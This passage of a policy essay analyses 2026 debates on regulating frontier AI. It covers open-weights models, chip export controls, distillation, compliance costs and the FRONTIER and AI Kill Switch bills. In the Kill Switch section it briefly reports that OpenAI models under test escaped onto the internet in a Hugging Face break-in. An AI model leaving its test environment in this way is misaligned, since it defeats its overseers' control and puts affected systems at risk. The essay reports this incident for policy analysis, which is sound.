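Amodei answered in Anthropic's statement on 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would fail. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression, and whether American businesses also use the model does not affect that danger. His second fear is that someone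 will use a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, but the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

He supported three other measures:

- no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling and workarounds
- action against distillation on an industrial scale, which he thinks lets China build better models than its chips would otherwise allow
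- mandatory safety testing, before release, of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei agreed with the letter that open models strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejected its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute even if everything goes well. He wanted testing to settle such questions, but admitted that it would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

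Hugging Face's experience doesn't refute Amodei on this. Software defenders can analyse an attack in hours and fix the vulnerability the same day. Nobody can protect a population from a biological attack that fast, so an open model that is a net benefit in computer security might still be a net harm in biology.

### Masnick's objection

Masnick replied that Anthropic would leave open models legal but ban whatever makes them good. Xe Iaso, a software developer, wrote in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026) that advocating "what amounts to a ban" on open-weights models is advocating a ban. Most of the best open models come from China. If Chinese companies can't get chips, can't distill and can't release a model until it passes a test, Americans may have few good open models left to download.

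The objection is strongest on testing. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add safeguards and try again. A developer of open weights can add safeguards too, but users can remove them, so a sensible tester would have to examine the model without them. In Tech Policy Press, one advocate of mandatory reviews accepts that the government must therefore ban models that fail, including open ones. Anthropic might say that banning such models is the purpose of a test, but two equally capable models, one open and one closed, could still get different results.

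Masnick argues that distilled models are bound to trail the frontier, because their makers first need access to a stronger model and then time to train on its outputs. If he is right, distilled models threaten Anthropic less than it suggests. But action against distillation would also do less harm to open models, since a developer with enough chips and talent could do without it, and this partly answers his own criticism. Amodei believes distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. That is close enough to take customers from Anthropic, so if he is right, the security and commercial concerns are both real.

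Chip controls, by contrast, restrict Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights. American companies that release open models would keep their access to chips. One of them, the startup Reflection AI, released its first open model, with 501 billion parameters, in October. Amodei's three measures would therefore hurt the open models people used most in 2026, without making open development impossible. In August he said he favoured rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" (Fortune, 2026). How much room would depend on the tests' threshold for a dangerous capability, which Amodei has not specified.

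### Who profits from openness

Axios observed that how a company makes money often predicts its position on open models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so cheap substitutes would reduce their margins. Nvidia sells chips, and each additional model people train or run can increase demand for them.

Nvidia has at least two more interests in Huang's dispute with Amodei over open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia had invested about $800 million in Reflection AI by October and was discussing deeper involvement. Amodei's first measure would also have the government end sales of powerful chips to China, a market that Nvidia would like to supply.

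Most of the other well-known signatories also have a stake. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers on which customers run open models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fund startups that build on open models, and companies such as Uber and DoorDash would like to pay less for AI. Atreides Management, the investment firm of Gavin Baker, a critic of Anthropic, signed too.

Yandle's coalition of bootleggers and Baptists can form against a rule as easily as for one. Here the researchers and the Open Source Initiative are the Baptists, since they would want open models even if nobody made money from them, and Nvidia is the bootlegger. The Baptists were more moderate than Nvidia. The Open Source Initiative called it "sensible" to seek a more mindful approach to developing and releasing powerful models before it warned against restrictions. Nvidia's profits don't make its arguments wrong,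 and neither do Anthropic's, but anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its business model should discount Nvidia's reassurances about as much.

### What the United States had restricted by December

By mid-October, the government had not banned Chinese open models or put their makers on the Entity List in response to the distillation claims, according to Zhou. It is unclear whether the letter contributed to this. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported in late August that the White House was still considering a ban despite the outcry, so the signatories did not persuade it quickly, if at all.

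Another possible explanation is that Trump's officials left Chinese models alone in October to avoid friction with Beijing, as they had in June. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off for that reason, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* on 17 June, five weeks before the letter. Sacks's support for open models was also an influence, and the signatories didn't have to win it.

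Congress was considering narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or buying software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's proposed defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai (listed under its older name, Zhipu). The ban would also cover models that others derive from those developers' models by fine-tuning or distillation. Neither measure had become law when Zhou wrote on 15 October.

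These bills could also affect companies outside government. An American startup that built its product on Kimi would have to rebuild it or give up federal customers. Many companies would avoid that risk by paying for a closed American model. Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents nearly 200 startups, had called a full ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). A procurement rule is much milder than a ban, but it would also push these companies away from models like Kimi.

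The binding restriction that did arrive was a rule on remote access to advanced American chips, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 15 November. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Chinese companies had been able to use data centres in other countries to rent chips they couldn't legally import. The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

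Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This makes Masnick's objection look stronger, because Washington left open weights legal and may still have halved the pace of a leading open developer. The rule closes the sort of workaround that Amodei had complained about in July, but that doesn't show that he brought it about, since American officials had been tightening chip controls on China for years, under two presidents.

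Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. In July it conceded that it could often identify the accounts behind distillation only after they had copied a great deal, and that no company could solve the problem alone. By October it had stopped customers from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning, and had built a system to detect bulk copying. According to Zhou, Anthropic claims that these steps cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%. Sacks suggested that such defences might make government action less necessary. For a rival, they may have much the same effect as regulation, but a rival can challenge a regulation in court or lobby to change it, and has no such recourse against Anthropic's terms of service.

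### A veto in California and an exemption in Europe

Open-source advocates had won earlier contests, when models were weaker. In July 2024 the Commerce Department issued a report that was mostly very welcoming of open weights, according to R Street's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*. Two months later, open-source advocates helped stop a state law.

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and be able to shut their models down. Developers of open models objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it to limit the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and to make anyone who spent over $10 million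 modifying a model responsible for the new version. Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and many academics still opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

The veto of SB 1047 was only a partial victory for open models. Newsom said he rejected the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. That reasoning supports regulating more models, including many open ones that the bill would have left alone. OpenAI and Google had also opposed the bill alongside open-source advocates, so the veto was not a case of rivals defeating incumbents. Anthropic gave the bill lukewarm support after amendments, and Musk backed it. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, under which large developers must publish their safety plans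 and report serious incidents, but it has no shutdown requirement.

Opponents of a bill can get it vetoed by persuading one person, but they may face another bill later. An exemption is harder to obtain because its supporters have to get it into a law that others want, but it lasts as long as the law does. Small producers in other industries have often preferred exemptions. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers don't have to prepare the technical documentation otherwise required for regulators and business customers if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

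This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure Anthropic used in its June framework. The exemption therefore helps a university or a small company, but not a developer that wants to publish weights at the frontier. In 2024, European legislators drew roughly the same line between harmless open models and capable ones that Amodei proposed in July 2026. The signatories of the July letter warned against "premature restrictions", so they were mostly asking Washington not to draw that line yet.

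### China as an argument and as a refuge

Advocates of open models often appeal to competition with China. A typical version, published in Just Security, is that most governments, universities and startups will build on open models because they can't afford anything else, so if America stops making them, the world will build on Chinese ones. Masnick compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that much of the internet runs on, and thinks the winner will supply the foundation for a generation of software.

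The argument works well for American open models but badly for Chinese ones. If it matters whose models the world builds on, a legislator might reasonably want to keep Kimi out of American products. Sharma thinks China is repeating Huawei's strategy in telephone networks by giving away model weights so it can sell the services around them and profit from the dependence. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* uses the rivalry to argue for testing and restricting Chinese models. The sponsors of the October bills evidently read the rivalry the same way. So citing the rivalry with China may help Reflection AI and Nvidia but hurt startups that already use Kimi.

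Releasing a model from another country is the one form of resistance that doesn't require persuading anybody in Washington. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, the day Amodei posted his statement and Nvidia launched its alliance. Congress could forbid American companies to use the weights, but it can't get them back. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who said that a ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". The article replies that people make the same argument against gun control, yet governments ban guns anyway and save lives. The comparison is imperfect, since a smuggler can't copy a gun a million times for free. But it partly holds, because a law that merely keeps dangerous models off the big hosting sites would deter careless users, who probably outnumber determined ones.

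This refuge also depends on Beijing. Lawfare doubts that the Chinese government will be comfortable for long with powerful models that anyone can strip of their safeguards. After China proposed export controls on AI technology in October, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, saw signs of a possible shift away from open weights. But the draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Still, American advocates of open models now rely on the Chinese government, which is not known for tolerance, to keep allowing such models, and on chips that the American government is trying to withhold.

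Nobody has yet used an open model to cause a disaster that the public remembers, and all of these methods may work less well if someone does. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* proposes permitting open models by default and restricting them only on good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Legislators may find that reasonable when there has been no recent disaster. But Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that as soon as someone kills two people with anthrax and an AI's help, the government will panic and "ban everything". Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also warns that a major misuse could turn the public against openness itself. Little data supports either forecast, but the Fable directive shows that officials will act within days on a flaw that has hurt nobody.

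If a government restricts open models, it will take a tool away from people like Hugging Face's security team, who had done nothing wrong. It would owe them a replacement, such as guaranteed access to a strong model that doesn't refuse defensive work and that they can run without sending secrets to a supplier. None of the three incumbents' summer plans promised defenders such access.

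## What licensing, open-weights limits and compute rules cost different developers

Lehane promises that federal safety rules would burden only a handful of rich labs. Sacks expects them to burden everyone trying to catch up with those labs, and Masnick expects good open models to disappear. Each could be right about a different rule. A law that costs Anthropic almost nothing might be impossible for a publisher of open weights to obey, and a different law might cost Anthropic a great deal but a startup nothing.

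### When a costly rule pays

A rule can hurt a leader's rivals more than it hurts the leader and still leave the leader worse off. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows when the leader gains instead, using a model of a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. A small firm keeps selling until serving one more customer costs as much as the customer pays. If a rule raises that cost, the small firms sell less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm collects the higher price on everything it sells, so it gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

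For a small change, their model implies that

price rise = r ÷ (1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s))

Here r is the increase in the small firms' cost of serving one more customer, and m is the dominant firm's share of the market. The elasticity d measures how readily buyers cut back when the price rises, and the elasticity s measures how readily the small firms expand.

Suppose a rule adds $2 to the small firms' cost of processing a given amount of text and 50 cents to the leader's. The leader has half the market, so m is 0.5. If s is 2 and d is 1, the price rises by $1 and the leader earns 50 cents more on every sale. If buyers are four times as sensitive to the price, so that d is 4, the price rises by only 40 cents. The leader earns 10 cents less on every sale, even though its rivals' costs rose four times as much as its own.

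AI customers will be very sensitive to price if they can switch to something the rule doesn't cover, such as a Chinese model that anyone can download. An incumbent that backed expensive safety rules while its cheap competitors stayed exempt would mostly hurt itself. An incumbent hoping to profit from such rules would therefore also want to restrict open models, which is roughly what Masnick suspects.

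Salop and Scheffman thought this strategy more credible than selling below cost to drive competitors out, because the dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first and can profit even if every rival survives. Their example was a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. They also found that a cost that falls equally on every firm can raise the whole industry's profits if newcomers can't enter and buyers have few alternatives.

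Buyers usually lose from these strategies because they pay more. But Salop and Scheffman noted that a strategy might also increase demand, as a safety rule could if it persuaded a hesitant hospital to buy AI. Their measure of welfare adds up only the gains of buyers and sellers and leaves out harm to anyone else, so it would not count the benefit of a law that prevented a pandemic.

### What a fixed cost does

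Safety rules mostly impose fixed costs. A developer has to write a plan, hire an auditor and test its models whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If a rule cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 4% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with revenue of $68 billion would spend about 0.03%.

This kind of comparison, often used to argue that safety rules entrench incumbents, is weaker evidence than it seems. The audit doesn't change what it costs the smaller company to serve one more customer, so that company has no new reason to sell less or charge more, and the leader can't raise its own price either. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the theory has traditionally dealt with rivals' variable costs. A fixed cost helps the leader mainly by making a competitor close or stopping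 one from starting, and if neither happens, the leader gains nothing for the $20 million it spent.

A fixed compliance cost of $20 million probably wouldn't close a company with revenue of $500 million, since it would take only 4% of that, but it might well close a company whose entire revenue is $20 million. Whether the cost protects incumbents therefore depends mostly on whether the law exempts the smaller company. However, a startup that outgrows the exemption suddenly owes the full amount, and might then sell itself to a larger company that already employs the auditors and lawyers.

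### Licensing

A licence also brings delay and uncertainty, and either could cost a developer more than the paperwork. Suppose a startup spends $10 million a month and has only one model to sell. It would spend $30 million during a 90-day review before making its first sale. An incumbent would wait just as long for its new model but could keep selling its old ones.

In absolute terms the incumbent might lose much more. If its new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, the same review would cost it $3 billion in revenue. The delay would matter less if its main competitors had to wait too, but a competitor abroad wouldn't. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could easily lose its lead because of a slow regulator.

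Officials' discretion creates uncertainty. A startup can plan for a 90-day review, but not for an official who may refuse or ask for something new. Incumbents usually cope better because they have lobbyists, lawyers and technical staff whom officials already know. Anthropic got Fable 5 back about two weeks after the June directive. A company of twenty people might have taken longer and run out of money first. Still, the administration used its discretion against two incumbents that summer, and they would be unlikely to spend money to get officials that kind of power.

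The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three bills Congress was considering in December that would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, and they call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three. The June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act was even further from licensing. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC* that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release.

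### Open weights

A closed developer runs its models on computers it controls, so it already has systems for monitoring them and shutting them down. If the law required it to monitor or shut down its models, it would mostly be paying to improve those systems.

No amount of spending would let a publisher of open weights comply with a shutdown duty, because it can't see or reach the copies people have downloaded. It could attach a licence forbidding misuse, but a criminal would ignore it. To be sure of complying, the publisher would have to keep the weights private, publish only models too weak for the law to cover, or move to another country. The duty is therefore very close to Salop and Scheffman's example of a standard that excludes rivals at almost no cost to the leader.

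Duties that end when a model is released are much fairer to open developers. Testing a model, publishing the results and explaining the safety plan cost about the same whether the developer then sells access or posts the weights. The tests may be harder to pass for an open model, but its developer can at least do the testing and reporting.

Legislators can soften a shutdown duty by limiting it to copies the developer controls, as Wiener did when he amended SB 1047. A developer that releases open weights can easily comply with that version, but it does little about the copies outside the developer's control, which were the original worry. Legislators therefore have to choose between a duty that rules out open models and one that barely applies to them.

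### Compute thresholds and chip controls

The two kinds of compute rule affect competition in nearly opposite ways. Training thresholds burden the developers that use the most computing power, usually the leaders, while export controls burden those that can't get chips, usually the leaders' foreign rivals.

As computing gets cheaper, the effect of a training threshold depends on whether legislators set it in operations or dollars. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations covers less expensive training runs over time. If the price of computing halved twice, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million, and a threshold that once applied only to rich companies would start to apply to modest ones. With a threshold in dollars, the same price drop would let developers use four times as much computing power before the law applied. This would burden newcomers less, but it would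 be riskier if capable models were also getting cheaper to train.

Chip controls fit the theory of raising rivals' costs better than any safety rule does. Developers need chips both to train models and to serve each customer, so a shortage raises a competitor's fixed and variable costs. The policy costs leading American developers little and may even make chips easier for them to buy. November's chip rule, for example, could slow Moonshot a great deal, but it exempts qualifying American buyers from some of its licence requirements.

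But an advantage for American developers doesn't prove that they brought about the policy. The policy also takes sales away from Nvidia, an American company far larger than most of those that benefit.

### Limits on capability

A ceiling on model capability, like the one OpenAI proposed in November, would at first help the companies that are behind. Suppose the leader's model scores 150 on some index, a rival's scores 130, and each company gains 10 points every six months. The gap would stay at 20 points without a ceiling, but a ceiling of 150 would let the rival catch up in a year. The two companies would then sell similar products and would probably have to compete on price, which would hurt the leader's profits.

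The same ceiling would stop the rival from pulling ahead, and newcomers often win customers by offering something clearly better. Customers choosing between equally good models might stay with the company they already use, so the leader could keep its sales even after losing its technical advantage.

If the safeguards that OpenAI wants at each limit include monitoring how people use the model, a publisher of open weights could never provide them. Open models would have to stay below the first limit permanently, while closed developers would move on to the next one.

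### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, has few of the features that critics of licensing fear. The July text sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the tier below plus others. Trahan has since revised the bill, so its thresholds may change.

The lowest tier covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever their revenue. These developers would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about a serious safety incident within 72 hours. A developer enters the second tier if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The third tier requires revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period.

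| | Who is caught | Main duties | Publisher of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A report with each model; incident reports within 72 hours | Covered, and able to comply |
| FRONTIER Act, second tier | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, in three years | A published safety plan, an annual audit, registration and a fee | Covered, and able to comply |
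| FRONTIER Act, third tier | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, in three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation, with reports at least every six months | Covered; release could be the hard part to justify |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least $500 million a year from a hosted system built with over $100 million of computing | The ability to suspend users and shut the system down; incident reports within 15 days | Usually outside, unless it also sells access |

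Franklin's claim that the bill applies only to a handful of companies is fair for the third tier but not for the other two. A company that had just entered the second tier, with three-year revenue of $50 million, would average about $17 million a year, less than the hypothetical $20 million annual cost of that tier's duties. But it would also be spending an average of $333 million a year on AI, mostly investors' money, so it could pay the $20 million, 6% of that spending, without much trouble. The developers who can't afford an audit spend less than $1 billion on AI, and the bill exempts them from audits.

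A well-funded lab with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. That seems a mistake for safety, but the rule is certainly not designed to crush newcomers.

In the second tier, a developer may not build, release or run a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject a developer as unsafe at this stage. Only the outside organisations that assess the largest developers need an actual licence.

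Those organisations could become a bottleneck, because few people can judge whether a frontier model might help to build a weapon, and the third-tier companies will want to hire many of them. Second-tier developers can use any competent auditor without a financial stake in them, but they would need much the same specialists. Salop and Scheffman listed scarce inputs among the ways a dominant firm can raise its rivals' costs. The bill partly anticipates the problem, as it would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many licensed assessors exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out.

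The bill's threshold for a frontier model may also exclude much of what the sponsors want to cover, since Anthropic would not have to report most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so if developers keep learning to do more with less computing, the law will cover a shrinking share of dangerous models. Startups and incumbents with efficient methods would both avoid the costs.

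### Open weights under the FRONTIER Act

The bill counts publishing weights as deployment because its definition includes making a model available for copying or modification. An American company that released a large enough open model would therefore have to file the same report as OpenAI. The bill also requires developers to protect "nonpublic model weights" from theft, but this wouldn't apply to weights a company has already published. Assessors of the largest developers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so an open developer could count the benefits to researchers and to defenders like Hugging Face's security team.

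The difficulty comes in an emergency, when the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines this as contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in certain kinds of incident. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them.

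OpenAI could obey such an order by switching a model off. A publisher of open weights could take down its own download page, but the order wouldn't clearly bind people who already had copies. The publisher would probably be complying with the law even though the danger continued. After a disaster, a legislator who noticed this leniency would be tempted to restrict publication in advance.

Another clause could cause trouble for startups that adapt open models. The bill's count of operations includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or other substantial change a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a startup that spent a few thousand dollars adapting an enormous open model would become a frontier developer. The clause could also be read as counting only work by the company that trained the original. The difference matters because breaking the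 reporting rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

The bill covers any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce, which probably includes Moonshot, but American officials would struggle to collect a daily fine from a company in China. An American developer of open models could end up paying for audits that its Chinese competitor ignores, and could then lose customers to that competitor.

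The emergency powers include limits that would help a small developer. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and prove that the evidence supports the order. Nobody else in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. But courts generally couldn't review a provisional order before it became final, and 45 days without sales could put a startup out of business even if it had done nothing wrong.

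### The AI Kill Switch Act

The other July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a higher threshold. As introduced in the U.S. Congress, it covers only companies that meet three conditions. A company must operate a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product containing such a system. It must offer that system to others through an interface, a hosted service or something similar. And it must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. An expert interviewed by TechTarget called that figure "very, very high" and thought it should reassure companies that merely use AI.

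The bill regulates large hosts of open models and mostly leaves the publishers alone. It exempts academic and other non-commercial use, and it usually would not cover a company that published weights without selling access to them. It would cover a cloud company that earned $500 million by running somebody else's open model, and that company could comply because it controls its own machines. It is less clear how to count the revenue of a company such as Meta, which could use a model inside its advertising business without selling the model separately.

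The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of who and what the law covers within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, national security and how a developer makes its weights available. The department could therefore extend the law to open publishers without another vote in Congress. Those publishers would then need to be able to stop the model from running, terminate users' access and suspend particular accounts, none of which they can do to copies other people have downloaded.

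The fines would burden a smaller company more. Failing to maintain the shutdown capability could cost up to $2 million a day, which is more than the $1.4 million or so that a company with $500 million a year in AI revenue takes in daily from AI. For the company with revenue of $68 billion, the maximum fine would be about 1% of a day's revenue. Officials would have to weigh good faith and culpability, and a company could avoid a penalty for a minor fault by fixing it within 30 days. Anthropic's framework, under which fines grow with revenue, would burden the smaller company less.

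Incumbents could also lose foreign customers because of a kill switch. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that other governments were increasingly wary of Washington's apparent control over American models. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. A foreign ministry worried about losing its AI in a diplomatic quarrel would have a good reason to download an open model such as Kimi instead, because nobody can turn it off. The bill would therefore help open models in that market.

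The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because its definition of an incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's models were being tested when they escaped. Arguably, though, the controlled test ended once they reached the internet. The FRONTIER Act is clearer because it makes loss of control of a frontier model reportable, with no general exception for tests.

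### What changed between June and July

The sponsors of the June draft chose to cover a frontier developer only if its gross revenue was above $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents and required large developers to hire a licensed assessor every six months.

In July the sponsors removed the revenue floor from the lowest tier, so the cheapest duties apply to any developer with a big enough model. They also cut the reporting time to 72 hours. Both changes make the law harder on newcomers. The sponsors made it easier on mid-sized firms by limiting the most expensive duty, the use of licensed assessors, to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. Together, the changes are roughly what one would expect from sponsors who cared about both safety and competition.

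### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois all use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, and all place the heaviest duties on large developers. Illinois defines these as developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish safety plans, and all frontier developers must report on new models and serious incidents. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

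Illinois went further by requiring an annual audit from an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the other two states have no such requirement. DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the audit. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, so nobody yet knows what they will cost.

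This similarity weakens one of the industry's main arguments for preemption, that companies can't cope with dozens of different state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states and everywhere else. A developer could write one safety plan and adjust it slightly for each state, though this would cost more if the next state passed a law unlike the existing ones.

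Incumbents influenced the Illinois law. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators amended it after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a safety group and the state's emergency agency. The changes clarified who may carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect company secrets. Legislators also ruled out lawsuits by private citizens and charged large developers proportional fees to administer the law. Clear audit rules help every company that needs an audit. Proportional fees favour the smaller ones, so an incumbent trying to burden its rivals would have asked for a flat fee.

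Specialists disagree on whether the federal penalties in the June draft were tougher than the states'. The June draft and the July bill both allow up to $1 million per violation and treat each day as a new violation. Zweifel-Keegan thought this would vastly increase companies' liability, because he read the state laws as capping the total at $1 million to $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the federal penalties might be weaker, because the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day. For a company that ignored the law for 100 days, the federal penalty of up to $100 million looks much harsher.

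### Evidence on compliance costs

The hypothetical $20 million may be far too high. A 2021 study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated what companies would pay under the EU's AI Act, then a proposal. It estimated that a new quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check and document its work, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Even the higher setup figure is about a fiftieth of $20 million.

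That estimate concerned "high-risk" systems such as software for screening job applicants, so it is a poor guide to costs for frontier models. A developer testing whether its model can help to make a virus needs biologists, security specialists and a great deal of computing power. An assessor who stays all year will also cost more than one who checks a file. But leading developers already do much of this testing voluntarily, so a law would add less to their costs than the full price of the tests. A newcomer that had done none of them would have to pay the full price.

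Evidence from other industries suggests that mid-sized companies often bear the heaviest burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang, 2022) used data on workers' occupations and tasks from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each workplace's wage bill spent on following government rules. The average was 1.34%. The share rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. Exemptions may protect the smallest firms, and the largest can spread the cost. This pattern fits the FRONTIER Act's second tier fairly well. But the paper measured wages under all kinds of regulation, and an AI company with 500 employees may have billions of dollars from investors.

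### What happened after the GDPR

Critics of technology regulation often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018, as proof that strict rules help big companies. Two careful studies of websites partly support this claim.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the EU began enforcing its privacy law, the GDPR, in May 2018, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated on a standard index. Google and Facebook gained relative to other suppliers. The overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they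 lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

Christian Peukert and colleagues, in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect to six months after. They too found that websites reduced their dealings with outside suppliers and that the market became more concentrated. All suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less and increased its share of important markets such as advertising and analytics.

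Neither study shows that Google profited. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the leading company gains only if its price rises by more than its costs, and a company can win a larger share of a shrinking market while earning less. The studies' results are better evidence of entrenchment than of a successful plan to raise rivals' costs, and some of that entrenchment was temporary.

The GDPR applied most of its duties to companies of every size, whereas the heaviest rules in the AI bills would apply only above thresholds of revenue and spending, so they would probably do less damage to small competitors. The GDPR also regulated thousands of suppliers that websites could swap fairly easily. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an AI rule could hardly make that market much more concentrated, but it could do more harm among the companies that adapt open models.

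Thresholds may protect small companies less than legislators hope. Peukert and colleagues found that websites not legally bound by the GDPR also reduced their dealings with outside suppliers. Something similar could happen in AI if large customers adopt the legal standard. A bank's lawyers might ask an exempt startup for an audit that the law requires only of OpenAI and its peers, and the startup would have to pay for one or lose the bank's business.

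## Who gained from safety laws passed after past disasters

Many of the laws that critics of AI regulation cite followed a scare, though the GDPR came out of years of negotiation and was not prompted by any particular accident. Carney says AI is hardly the first industry whose biggest companies demanded regulation, and people who share his suspicion often cite the Chicago meatpackers of 1906.

Such stories tend to combine three claims that can each be true without the others: that large firms sought the law, that they gained from it, and that it left the public worse off. A company may fight a law that later makes it richer, or profit from one that also saves lives. Four American laws and one failed bill show several of these combinations.

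### Meat inspection, 1906

In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel that described diseased animals, poisoned rats and mouldy sausage in Chicago's stockyards. Sinclair cared mainly about the workers, but his readers cared about the meat, and meat sales fell. On 4 June President Theodore Roosevelt sent Congress a report by two investigators. His accompanying message, *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (Roosevelt, 1906), urged Congress to pass Senator Albert Beveridge's inspection bill.

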